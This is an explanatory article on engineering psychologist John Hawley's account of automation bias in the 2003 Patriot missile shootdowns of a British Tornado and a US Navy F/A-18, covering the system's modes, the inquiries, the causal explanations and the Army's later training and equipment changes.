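# John Hawley on automation bias and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

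## The Patriot system and the two shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based air and missile defence system that the US Army has operated since the 1980s. During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The military term for killing or shooting down one's own or allied forces is fratricide. John K. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, and in 2004 he led the Army's assessment of the human side of the two shootdowns. He concluded that automation had turned the operators into monitors of a computer, a job they had not been prepared for.

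### The parts of a Patriot unit

Patriot's basic unit is the battery, or fire unit. In the Gulf War of 1991, according to the Army history *The Patriot Air Defense System*, a battery had about 88 soldiers, one radar and up to eight launchers, each carrying four missiles. The radar sits on a trailer, and its 5,000 or more radiating elements scan a broad arc of sky from the horizon to almost overhead. The battery's computer classifies each object the radar follows, called a track, for example as an aircraft or a missile. The operators work in the engagement control station, a van with computers and screens that sends firing commands to the launchers. They see the sky as a set of symbols, so they depend heavily on the computer's classification.

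Each Patriot battery belongs to a battalion. The battalion's command post, the Information and Coordination Central, connects the batteries with each other and with higher headquarters, and a tactical director runs the air battle from there. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot units belong to the Army but fight under the operational control of the Air Force. An Air Force controlling authority grants permission to engage.

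In 2003 that permission mattered less than it might seem. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in the Iraq war. Its task was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, short-range missiles such as the Scud. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions such as those from the battery's own radar. Crews were therefore not supposed to shoot at aircraft, but they could treat a track as a legitimate target once the computer had labelled it as either kind of missile.

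### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

A Patriot engagement begins with the same steps in both of the system's operating modes. The radar detects an object and the computer classifies it. The crew then combine this with outside information, such as reports from battalion, to judge whether the track is hostile and whether the rules of engagement permit a shot. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can still abort the missile in flight.

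The modes thus give opposite results when a crew does nothing, whether from doubt or lack of time. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, the operator has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Patriot's modes fit these neighbouring levels fairly well, so switching between them looks like a small step.

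Hawley regards the difference between Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes as large. In semi-automatic mode, operators get more computer support than they did on the older Hawk system, but they still make the decisions. Automatic mode is mostly all-or-none. It has few "decision leverage points", Hawley's term for places where an operator can influence the engagement logic while it is running.

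A launcher can also be either ready or in standby. A launcher in standby does not fire even when the system is in automatic mode, which became important in the second shootdown.

### From Safeguard to the Gulf War

Hawley once asked an engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the logic of the automatic mode had come from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, the first operational US anti-ballistic missile system, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone authorized it to fire, the computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for Safeguard, since the tolerance for risk in a nuclear war is very high. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, where the chance of misidentifying an object is much greater.

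Hawley took part in development studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded the system in January 1984. Some in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode. The studies supported the opposite view, at least for conventional air threats, because the algorithms could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The first tactical guidance to units was therefore not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because Safeguard had made it available and because some Cold War situations might have called for it.

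The first Patriots could shoot down only aircraft. From 1988 the Army upgraded them to engage tactical ballistic missiles as well, which changed the argument about automation because crews had little time to work through each step. An Iraqi Scud came down at about six times the speed of sound, and Patriot's control computer fired two interceptors, or gave the signal to fire them, less than a minute before impact. Patriot crews engaged Scuds in automatic mode in January 1991, and by Hawley's account the apparent success made the Army complacent and then unduly trusting. He also mentions anecdotal reports of near-fratricides in that war, which did not lead the Army to change course.

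Iraq had lengthened its Scuds to extend their range, and the modified missiles tended to break up as they fell, so five of them could appear on the radar as fifteen. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, the Army's own history, records that after a night of such clutter over Riyadh on 21–22 January 1991, many batteries switched to manual launching: the computer did its usual work and prompted a crew member, who fired. Hawley and colleagues, however, describe the ballistic missile engagements of both Gulf wars as "fully automatic, operator-monitored". Both descriptions may be true of different batteries or weeks, but crews in 1991 evidently had some experience of manual launching. Patriot's success was also doubtful. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC News report on the F/A-18 investigation, says that the congressional audit office later credited Patriot with at most four of 47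 Scuds.

How the Army operated Patriot in 2003 is less in doubt, because a separate inquiry by the Defense Science Board agrees with Hawley. The board described the operating protocol of that war as "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The sequence is known mainly from the British inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). At 2.48 in the morning, local time, the pilot had just begun his descent and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. Their equipment sent the track an IFF (identification friend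 or foe) signal, a coded query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no answer. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, the rules allowed the battery to defend itself, and the crew fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry judged that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. The British summary does not specify which mode the battery was using, but it describes the crew as launching the missile, rather than the computer firing by itself. According to FlightGlobal, the same battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, which would have made it easier for the crew to believe they were seeing another.

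The British board found a chain of contributory factors, several of them technical:

- The classification criteria were very broad. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The board thought they should have matched the known Iraqi threat much more closely.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault that the crew did not know about. It passed a ground check before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the whole mission. A power failure was the likeliest cause, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit.
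- The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but no one had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached battalion only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and so lacked the wider picture of the airspace in which they might have recognised a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

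The board also faulted the self-defence rules, the firing doctrine and training, the misleading instructions to aircrew on flying without IFF, and return routes planned without regard to where the Patriot batteries were.

US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. But a silent transponder is dangerous only when the other criteria are loose enough for an aircraft to meet them, and the British account explains more on this point. The importance of the missing Mode 1 codes is less clear, because they would have made no difference if a power failure had silenced the whole transponder.

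### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units put their launchers in standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This gave commanders the "second look" that Hawley says they apparently wanted. The second shootdown happened under this arrangement.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and were near Karbala, where Patriot batteries were covering the advance of the Army's 3rd Infantry Division. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary of what happened. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion command post, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were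 the target. As the reports reinforced one another, everyone involved became "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant this as preparation, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so any launcher that became ready could fire, and the first available one did. The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. This is consistent with Central Command's less specific finding, quoted by NBC News, that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated". Two interceptors went up. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that he saw them launch and tried to evade, but by his father's account they destroyed the aircraft in less than ten seconds.

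The accounts differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command said the operators mistook the jet for a missile but did not explain how. Hawley likewise wrote in his earlier article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the F/A-18 "was misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile". In *Patriot Wars*, he instead describes a false ballistic missile track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The interceptor in that account was a PAC-3, a newer type that uses its own seeker on the final approach and destroys its target by colliding with it. The seeker found no missile and picked up the F/A-18, and the interceptor steered into the jet.

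If the first version is right, Patriot mistook an aircraft for a missile, as it had with the Tornado, and tighter classification criteria might have helped. If the second is right, the radar picture was false before any classification, and the F/A-18 was shot down because it happened to be near the spot where the seeker began its search. Hawley's later version is more detailed, but the published findings do not establish which is right. In both versions, the agreement between the two batteries was weaker evidence than it appeared, because they used the same type of equipment and received reports of each other's detections.

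An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. In 2003, after the second shootdown, the Air Force had withdrawn Patriot units' authority to engage targets, even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles during the war.

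### The wider technical findings

The Defense Science Board examined both shootdowns along with a third incident, in which a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Its task force warned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes, but it did identify shortfalls in the system around the crews. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", and the Tornado's faulty transponder was one case of this. Training exercises had already exposed the weakness, and the task force was puzzled that no one had fixed it.

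The task force was equally critical of the data links. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis warships did not routinely exchange and match their tracks. A battery could be "very much alone", and even its connection to battalion was sometimes weak. The task force also judged Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic protocol a poor match for the war in Iraq. Such a protocol suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were very few enemy missiles and a great many friendly aircraft.

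### Eleven engagements, 41,000 flights

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts nine successful engagements of ballistic missiles and two fratricides, so 18 percent of the engagements were fratricides. The Defense Science Board classed eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The 18 percent figure prompted the Army's air defence commander to ask for Hawley's assessment.

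The fratricide rate is based on only 11 engagements, so it supports very few conclusions. One fewer fratricide would have lowered it to 10 percent, and one more would have raised it to 25 percent. If the engagements are treated as independent draws, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for two fratricides in 11 engagements runs from about 2 to 52 percent. But the engagements were not independent, because units changed their procedures after the Tornado shootdown. Patriot's operational tests provide better evidence of a lasting fault. Hawley reports that a series of them had shown that the system misclassified tracks.

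The rate also leaves out the friendly aircraft at which Patriot did not fire. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of the war, while nine ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot protected. The Defense Science Board rounded this to 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile. Suppose Patriot correctly identifies all nine missiles and misclassifies a fraction *f* of the friendly flights as missiles. The share of tracks classified as missiles that really are missiles is then 9 / (9 + 41,000 × *f*).

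| Assumed error rate per friendly flight | False "missiles" | Real missiles | Share of "missile" tracks that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 96% |

A classifier that correctly identifies 99.9 percent of friendly flights would still produce more than four false missiles for each real one. The error rates here are invented, and the number of flights is only a rough measure of the chances for error, because many flights never came near a battery and others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with about 60 fire units in the field, Patriot units could have sighted friendly aircraft millions of times. At two million sightings, an error rate of one in a million would produce two false missiles.

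Engineers had designed the Patriot's automatic logic for a massed attack, in which an operator who accepted every missile symbol would nearly always have been right. Over Iraq in 2003, accepting every symbol was safe only if the classifier almost never erred, and the crews had no figure for its error rate.

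## Hawley's explanation, from the 1992 warning to the 2004 assessment

### The warnings before the war

In 1992 Hawley was working on automated command and control at Fort Bliss, Texas, then the home of the Army's air defence school. He had been reading the research on how people work with automation, and he concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot's automatic mode as it had in the Gulf War. He recalls in *Patriot Wars* that he urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious but "got nowhere". He wrote an unpublished paper, "The Human Side of Automation", to focus the discussion.

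Twelve years later he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the shootdowns. A few days afterwards he saw a copy on the desk of a senior warrant officer who had been one of the inquiry's lead technical specialists. The warrant officer told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. This is Hawley's own recollection, and the warrant officer already knew what had happened. Hawley and two colleagues issued a report under the same title in 2005, but it cannot confirm the remark because they wrote it after the shootdowns and drew on later research.

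A better check is Hawley's *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994), which covers his work from October 1992 to September 1993. In it he already described the operator's shift from controlling a system to supervising a computer, and he named two resulting problems. Operators who take little part in routine control lose situation awareness, so they are slow to notice that something is wrong and slow to decide what to do about it. Their skills also decay because they rarely work the system by hand. He expected the drawbacks of badly designed automation to show most clearly in critical events and at a high pace of operations. He also observed that military units trained for automated systems much as they had for manual ones, and he cited another researcher's warning that operators easily lose track of which mode a system is in.

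All of this is relevant to the 2003 shootdowns, especially the remark about modes. In the 1994 note, Hawley foresaw how operators would struggle, but he did not mention fratricide, crews who trust the computer too much, or misclassified tracks, such as friendly aircraft labeled as missiles. He may have mentioned them in 1992, since he had known about the brittleness of Patriot's algorithms for a decade. Judged by the 1994 text, "predicted everything" is too strong.

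He did have a possible remedy in mind: flexible automation, in which operators choose how much work to hand to the computer and change the division as the situation requires. On Patriot they could have picked a level anywhere between the semi-automatic and automatic modes. For instance, they could have identified tracks largely by hand and let the computer engage the ones they had identified, which would have put human judgement at the step where Patriot went wrong in 2003. Hawley was hopeful but not confident. He wrote that flexible automation was "not a panacea" and that no one had evidence that operators would choose their levels sensibly. In one simulated air defence task, computer support gave operators more time for the most urgent tracks, but they handled the less urgent ones worse than operators without it. Hawley planned to study the question on a purpose-built simulator, but the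 contract ended for lack of funds before he could finish.

### How automation changes the operator's job

Hawley and colleagues gave the full theory in their 2005 report, *The Human Side of Automation*. It starts from supervisory control, in which a computer runs the process from moment to moment while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. The person no longer acts on or sees the process directly. Hawley calls this the operator's role change and thinks it follows from automation whether or not designers intend it.

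The difficulty of the new role depends on which tasks the operator keeps. Engineers call the division of tasks between people and machines function allocation. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed giving people and machines the tasks each did better, which worked while machines could do little that resembled judgement. As machines improved, many designers adopted the simpler rule of automating everything they could, which left people with whatever was too difficult or too expensive to automate.

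The leftover tasks can be unreasonable because they demand too much of the operator or, more often under automation, too little. Hawley and colleagues cite vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers have tried to keep operators alert by making them fill in a log, but people can do this without thinking about what the entries mean.

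The tasks may also fail to form a coherent job. To intervene well, an operator needs a mental model of how actions and events in the process lead to results. Someone who performs unrelated steps has little chance to build one. Hawley and colleagues consider this a subtler and more serious danger than a workload that is too high or too low.

The limits of human vigilance explain less about the 2003 shootdowns than their prominence in Hawley's work suggests. In a typical vigilance failure, a bored operator misses a real signal. The Patriot crews noticed their signals at once and responded, but the signals were false. Long hours of inactivity could still have left them with a poor picture of the airspace when the alarm came, which is a problem of situation awareness.

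The theory's central difficulty is the "Catch-22" of supervisory control, as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) call it in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*. An organisation installs a machine because it expects the machine to do the job better than people, then keeps a person there to overrule the machine when it is wrong. That person must recognise errors in a task at which the machine is supposedly superior, with little recent practice and often only seconds to act.

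Experience does not easily solve this. The first supervisors of an automated system can draw on skills they learned by working manually, but their successors never acquire those skills. Simulators help only with faults that someone has thought of. Hawley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which more reliable automation did more harm when it failed. Operators of a machine that is nearly always right have little reason to check it and little practice at catching its mistakes.

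### What each Patriot mode asks of the operator

Patriot's modes show what role change means in practice, though Hawley and colleagues did not place the system on Sheridan's ten-level scale. The table covers a case in which the computer labels a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile. It includes the standby arrangement that units adopted between the two shootdowns.

| Patriot setting | Sheridan level | If the crew does nothing | The operator's job |
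|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | 5 | No shot | Find sufficient reason to approve this engagement |
| Automatic, launchers ready | 6 | The system fires | Find a reason to veto before time runs out |
| Automatic, launchers in standby | No exact match | No shot | Remember that readying a launcher releases the system to fire |

At level five, semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the crew approves, while at level six, automatic mode, it fires unless the crew vetoes the shot in time. Let *a* be the chance that a crew approves a false missile track, *v* the chance that it rejects the track, and *n* the chance that it does neither in time, so that *a* + *v* + *n* = 1. If the crew behaves the same way in both modes, the system fires with probability *a* in semi-automatic mode and *a* + *n* in automatic mode. Semi-automatic mode therefore reduces the chance of firing on a false track by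 *n*, the chance that the crew is still undecided.

In an invented example, a hesitant crew approves 40 percent of false tracks, rejects 20 percent and remains undecided on 40 percent. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode would double its rate of wrong shots, from 40 to 80 percent, because the system would also fire on the undecided tracks. If a crew drilled to react fast approved 90 percent, rejected 5 percent and hesitated over 5 percent, the same switch would raise its rate only from 90 to 95 percent. The example illustrates Hawley's later remark in Armed Forces Journal that poorly trained operators can turn a highly automated system into a fully automated one.

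Hawley has judged semi-automatic mode differently at different times. *Patriot Wars* treats it as a mode in which people really make the decisions, but in 1994 he was much more sceptical. Operators in that mode responded to the machine's decisions with a series of keyboard entries and switch actions, which he saw as little different from filling in a log. The mode gave commanders the impression of meaningful human control, but he doubted that the operators had it. If he was right in 1994, a return to semi-automatic mode would not have been enough to prevent mistakes like those of 2003.

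### The Patriot Vigilance project

Hawley's 2004 assessment began with an email from Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, who asked, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" Vane described the crews' work as almost a full day of boredom followed by a minute of panic. When the email reached Hawley, he told his director that the shootdowns did not surprise him.

Vane's concerns gave the project its name, Patriot Vigilance. According to Hawley, the general believed that operators had not been vigilant, had not understood what their displays showed, and had placed "absolute trust in automation". Vane wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached the point where incidents like these two were almost inevitable. The official boards of inquiry had already examined both in detail, and he did not want another reconstruction.

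Hawley's team spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 on the assessment. They read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watched Patriot crews train and operate. Hawley does not say whether they interviewed the crews who had fired the missiles. In October the team briefed Vane and recommended that the Army redefine the operators' role so that people had real oversight of engagements, and that it reconsider how much expertise crews needed.

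For Hawley and his colleagues, real oversight meant positive human control, which they define as firing decisions that rest on "conscious problem solving and discernment" rather than on acquiescence to the system's recommendation. The Defense Science Board made similar proposals in a report a month after the briefing. It wanted Patriot to move towards keeping a "man in the loop" and crews to train on confusing scenarios that included events no one had briefed them about.

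### The causal model

The model that Hawley's team gave Vane begins with undisciplined automation, which means automating functions without regard for the people who must do the remaining tasks. Patriot's designers expected operators to handle whatever the system could not. But according to Hawley, the designers paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train for them, or how they affected the reliability of the whole system.

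One leftover task was to catch the computer's classification errors. Operational tests had exposed these errors, but software upgrades did not fully correct them, and training and operating procedures did not cover them. Developers kept looking for technical solutions, such as more artificial intelligence. They assumed operators would compensate in the meantime, but no one tested whether operators could.

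The Army's MANPRINT (Manpower and Personnel Integration) programme, which has existed since the mid-1980s to bring human factors into equipment design, should have caught this. When Hawley's team reviewed some 20 years of MANPRINT's Patriot assessments, they found many comments on controls, displays and symbols but no discussion of supervisory control or of whether crews had enough expertise. Evaluators had tended to dismiss human performance problems as training issues to fix later, and most went unfixed.

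Hawley next points to what the Army's board of inquiry called a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, the culture around it encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Users continued to believe that the system would not mistake aircraft for missiles.

Training strengthened that belief. The board criticised the Army for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgement. Crews learned to fight an air battle much as they learned to pack up and move the battery, as a sequence of steps. Hawley and colleagues found that instructors taught facts about air defence and how to work the buttons, but gave little attention to deciding what to do in a particular situation. Because the Army also evaluated crews on drills, the crews and their commanders could believe that the crews were ready for combat. The board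 concluded that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

The Army then tended to assign inexperienced people to key positions in the engagement control station and the battalion command post. Hawley adds in *Patriot Wars* that after the Gulf War the Army had reduced its crews' experience and training. The final result, in Hawley's account, was automation bias, in which operators monitored the system poorly and accepted its recommendations uncritically. Hawley traced this to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. He did not want readers to blame the operators, who in his view did what the Army had trained them to do.

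The links in Hawley's explanation are plausible, and the board's criticisms support several of them, but it is much harder to establish how much each contributed. The crews who engaged nine real ballistic missiles had the same software, training and culture, and trusting the computer worked well for them. Hawley had no comparison group, such as better-trained crews facing the same false tracks, and two incidents are too few to separate half a dozen causes. His model can explain why Patriot crews were vulnerable in general, but it cannot show that better training or more experienced operators would have prevented either shootdown.

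Readers outside the Army also have to rely on Hawley's selection of evidence, because several of the board's phrases come from classified reports. He was not a neutral investigator, since he had warned of trouble since 1992 and the general who requested the study had already named inattention and excessive trust as the problem. The Defense Science Board's agreement partly offsets this, but it supports the recommendations more directly than the causal chain.

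### Does automation bias fit the two shootdowns?

The term "automation bias" can cover several failures. A crew may ignore evidence that the computer is wrong, or fail to look at it. It may have no such evidence, or no time to use it. Or it may misunderstand what the system is about to do because it has lost track of the mode. Hawley defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance, and only the first of these failures clearly fits that definition. Training in critical thinking helps a crew that neglects evidence, but a crew that lacks evidence or time needs better data or more time, and a crew that is confused about the mode needs clearer displays and controls.

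The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little evidence that the computer was wrong. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's poor connection to battalion cut them off from information that might have raised doubts. They also had little time, about one minute according to the British inquiry and less than ten seconds according to Hawley, who may have been measuring a shorter part of the sequence.

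Over-trust still played some part, because the crew could have waited, and the British inquiry thought the computer would probably have corrected itself if they had. But if the symbol had been correct, waiting could have killed them. Testers knew that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the crews' training left this out. Although the Army knew enough to show that the crew's trust was unwarranted, that trust was fairly reasonable given what the crew had been told. Their situation is better described as a lack of usable evidence than as automation bias.

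Confusion about the mode explains the launch against the F/A-18. Even a tactical director who deeply distrusted Patriot's classifications could have given the same order without expecting the system to fire. The standby arrangement was a precaution against trusting the system too much. Hawley's 1994 remark about losing track of modes fits this event better than the last link of his 2004 model does.

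Automation bias is a better explanation of why everyone believed the missile was real. The people involved seem to have treated the two batteries' reports as independent confirmation. Even so, the published accounts mention no evidence available before the launch that should have changed their minds.

Hawley's diagnosis explains the Army's conduct better than that of the individual crews. The Army had test results that contradicted its confidence in Patriot, and it had years to act on them.

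### Technical faults as a rival explanation

Others emphasized equipment. In Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of operational testing, said joint tests as early as the early 1990s had revealed communications problems in telling friend from foe. He said fixing them "clearly was not a priority". An Army briefing written soon after the war described "too many points of failure".

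The technical explanation is strong for the Tornado. A working transponder would have prevented the engagement even with a badly trained crew, and without one, a well-trained crew might still have fired at a track that looked like a missile. The explanation is less clear for the F/A-18. If interference created the false track, removing the interference would have prevented the shootdown, but so would a tactical director who remembered which mode the system was in.

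Technical faults don't explain why the Army relied on equipment that its own tests had shown to be unreliable. Hawley argues that developers and users counted on operators to make up for the errors without checking whether operators could. Coyle's account is compatible with this, since he too describes a known weakness that no one treated as urgent. The two explanations conflict mainly over what to fix first. Better identification equipment would show crews fewer false missiles, while Hawley's recommendations would help crews deal with the ones that remain.

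### The case against the reprimand

The dispute over the tactical director was about how far one person should be held responsible for such a failure. The Army board justified the reprimand by saying he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. This is the clearest official claim in either shootdown that someone ignored evidence that the computer was wrong. Hawley does not say what the evidence was.

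He thinks the reprimand was unwarranted for several reasons. The board knew that the target was an F/A-18 and could pick out the signs that pointed to it, but he doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had hit. They had fired at what the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Both crews had acted as the Army trained them to, in a command climate that rewarded it, and they held widespread but mistaken beliefs about Patriot's reliability. The short time available also supports his view. If the interceptors reached the jet in less than ten seconds, as the pilot's father said, the director had only that long to realise that the system had fired, doubt the track and order an abort.

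These arguments are strongest on the failure to abort, which was the basis of the board's case as Hawley reports it. They are weaker on the order that led to the launch, because a tactical director could reasonably be expected to know which mode his batteries were in, however much he trusted their radar. Hawley told the officer who had led the inquiry that human factors research supported its conclusions and recommendations, so he largely accepted the board's account of what had gone wrong, though he objected to the punishment.

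## Repairs, retraining and field tests after 2004

Hawley's team kept working with the air defence branch for about five years after the 2004 briefing. They tried to put into practice the briefing's two recommendations, which were to give operators real oversight of engagements and to develop more expert crews. The Army changed its equipment more readily than its training.

### Weapon Safe and the Fire Coordination Center

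The Army added a control called Weapon Safe after the F/A-18 shootdown exposed the flaw in keeping launchers in standby. Hawley explained in Armed Forces Journal that it prevents automatic engagements, as standby did, but without that flaw. Operators must explicitly consent before the system engages a track, so they again approve shots rather than veto them.

Weapon Safe would probably have prevented the launch against the F/A-18, because the tactical director readied the launchers without meaning to shoot. It would have done little to protect the Tornado, because the Patriot crew believed the symbol on their screen and chose to fire. A consent step stops shots that nobody intended or that a crew still doubts, but a crew that trusts a false track will consent.

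The other design change was meant to move engagement decisions from the crew in the engagement control station to the battalion command post. In 2003 the crew conducted engagements under the battalion's direction, and the Army came to accept that "two people inside a van" could no longer do this job. It proposed a Fire Coordination Center, a new part of the command post that Hawley compares to the combat information center on a Navy Aegis cruiser. If the concept worked, the center would become the "trigger-puller" for Patriot units. The Army first had to show that the center gave people a better picture of the airspace and that they could still decide in time.

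The center also depended on good communications. The battery that shot down the Tornado could reach battalion only through a radio relay, so moving its firing decision to battalion would have made that weak link more important. The center does not seem to have taken over firing decisions from the van. In research for the Army Research Institute from 2014 to 2016, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings found that the tactical control officer, who leads the crew in the van, still typically made the firing decision (*Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, 2017).

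### The PDB-6 test

The Army developed a software package, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), to correct many of the deficiencies of 2003. It tested PDB-6 with an operational unit and used the same test to examine the Fire Coordination Center. The unit trained from autumn 2005 through summer 2006, and Hawley's team evaluated the human side.

The training worried them well before the test began. The unit was completing its scheduled events, but individuals and crews were not reaching their performance objectives. Hawley writes that this was partly because trainers concentrated on holding the events rather than on what the soldiers could do afterwards, and gave too little attention to fighting the air battle, which was the purpose of the test. He also cites inadequate standards, teaching methods that did not suit the job, and poor feedback to crews. Hawley and two colleagues had described the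 same faults in their training report of March 2006, while the unit was still preparing.

During the test, fratricides like those of 2003 were "still all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, incorrectly matched tracks and lost network connections. Hawley gives no count, so the rate cannot be compared with the war's two fratricides in 11 engagements.

The test also could not show how much of the trouble came from the software. A wrong shot by a poorly trained crew may result from the crew, the system or both. To separate these causes, the Army would have needed to test well-trained crews on the same software, or crews of equal skill on the old and new versions. Testers made the causes even harder to separate by rewriting events to get around what the crews could not do. The test is therefore good evidence that this combination of soldiers and equipment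 was unsafe, but poor evidence about the value of the new software or the Fire Coordination Center.

The Army Evaluation Center concluded that operators needed more training for PDB-6 than the Army's standard provided. Hawley took this to mean that Patriot had become too complex for its crews to use effectively without better training. By early 2011, according to Armed Forces Journal, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, J. Michael Gilmore, had reached the same conclusion about what was then the latest Patriot test.

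These findings had little effect because the Army handled equipment faults and training faults differently. When a test exposes an equipment problem, the programme manager must produce a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. After the PDB-6 test, the evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands responsible for training. It could tell them about the problem, but they did not have to respond. Hawley says his team came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release of the software on the promise of later fixes. The request for that release mostly ignored the human performance problems.

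### Why earlier reviews missed the change

Shortly before the test ended, the Army officer responsible for Patriot's requirements asked Hawley's team how 20 years of human-factors work had missed all this. The question led Hawley to review the old assessments.

Hawley found that reviewers had concentrated on controls and displays because they kept using methods suited to a manually operated system. They checked the system against a military design standard and relied on questionnaires and interviews with users. But a display can be legible even when its operator cannot judge whether a symbol is correct. Questionnaires have a similar limit, because operators who are new to an automated function "don't know what they don't know". A crew that fully trusted the computer's classifications would have had no reason to report a problem with them.

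The operator's job also changed gradually. Each upgrade added some automation, but no single upgrade seemed to create a new job. Reviewers divided their work into separate fields, including equipment design, staffing, training and safety. Several of these fields were needed to judge whether automation had created a job that required a different kind of training, but no one was responsible for combining them. Testers treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than as part of the system's performance.

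Human-factors researchers had widely discussed two warnings from outside the programme, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the US cruiser Vincennes in 1988. Hawley found no mention of either in the Patriot documents. He acknowledges that some reviewers may have noticed the problem without recording it. His criticism carries some weight because it is directed at his own profession.

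### Training crews to doubt the machine

Hawley bases his argument about training on a distinction between routine and adaptive expertise. Crews with routine expertise can handle situations that are what they appear to be, while adaptive expertise lets them recognise when a situation is not what it appears to be and work out what to do. Crews need routine expertise first, but Hawley and colleagues argue that Army training largely stopped there.

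The Army certifies Patriot crews through a series of numbered "tables", and Table VIII is the entry standard. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, describe one battalion that required soldiers to pass Table VIII within 180 days of arrival and Table XII within 270. Experienced air defenders told them that Table VIII was really a "learners permit". It was also the "limited standard" that the Army's board of inquiry had criticised after the shootdowns.

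Hawley and colleagues recommend deliberate practice to get beyond that level. A coach picks exercises that target particular skills, watches closely, explains why each decision was right or wrong, and lets the trainee try again. Much of the unit training they observed was closer to free play, in which a crew works through a scenario without close supervision. A crew can fight many simulated battles this way and repeat the same mistake in each. Scenarios become less useful after about three uses, because trainees recognise them and start playing to win the exercise.

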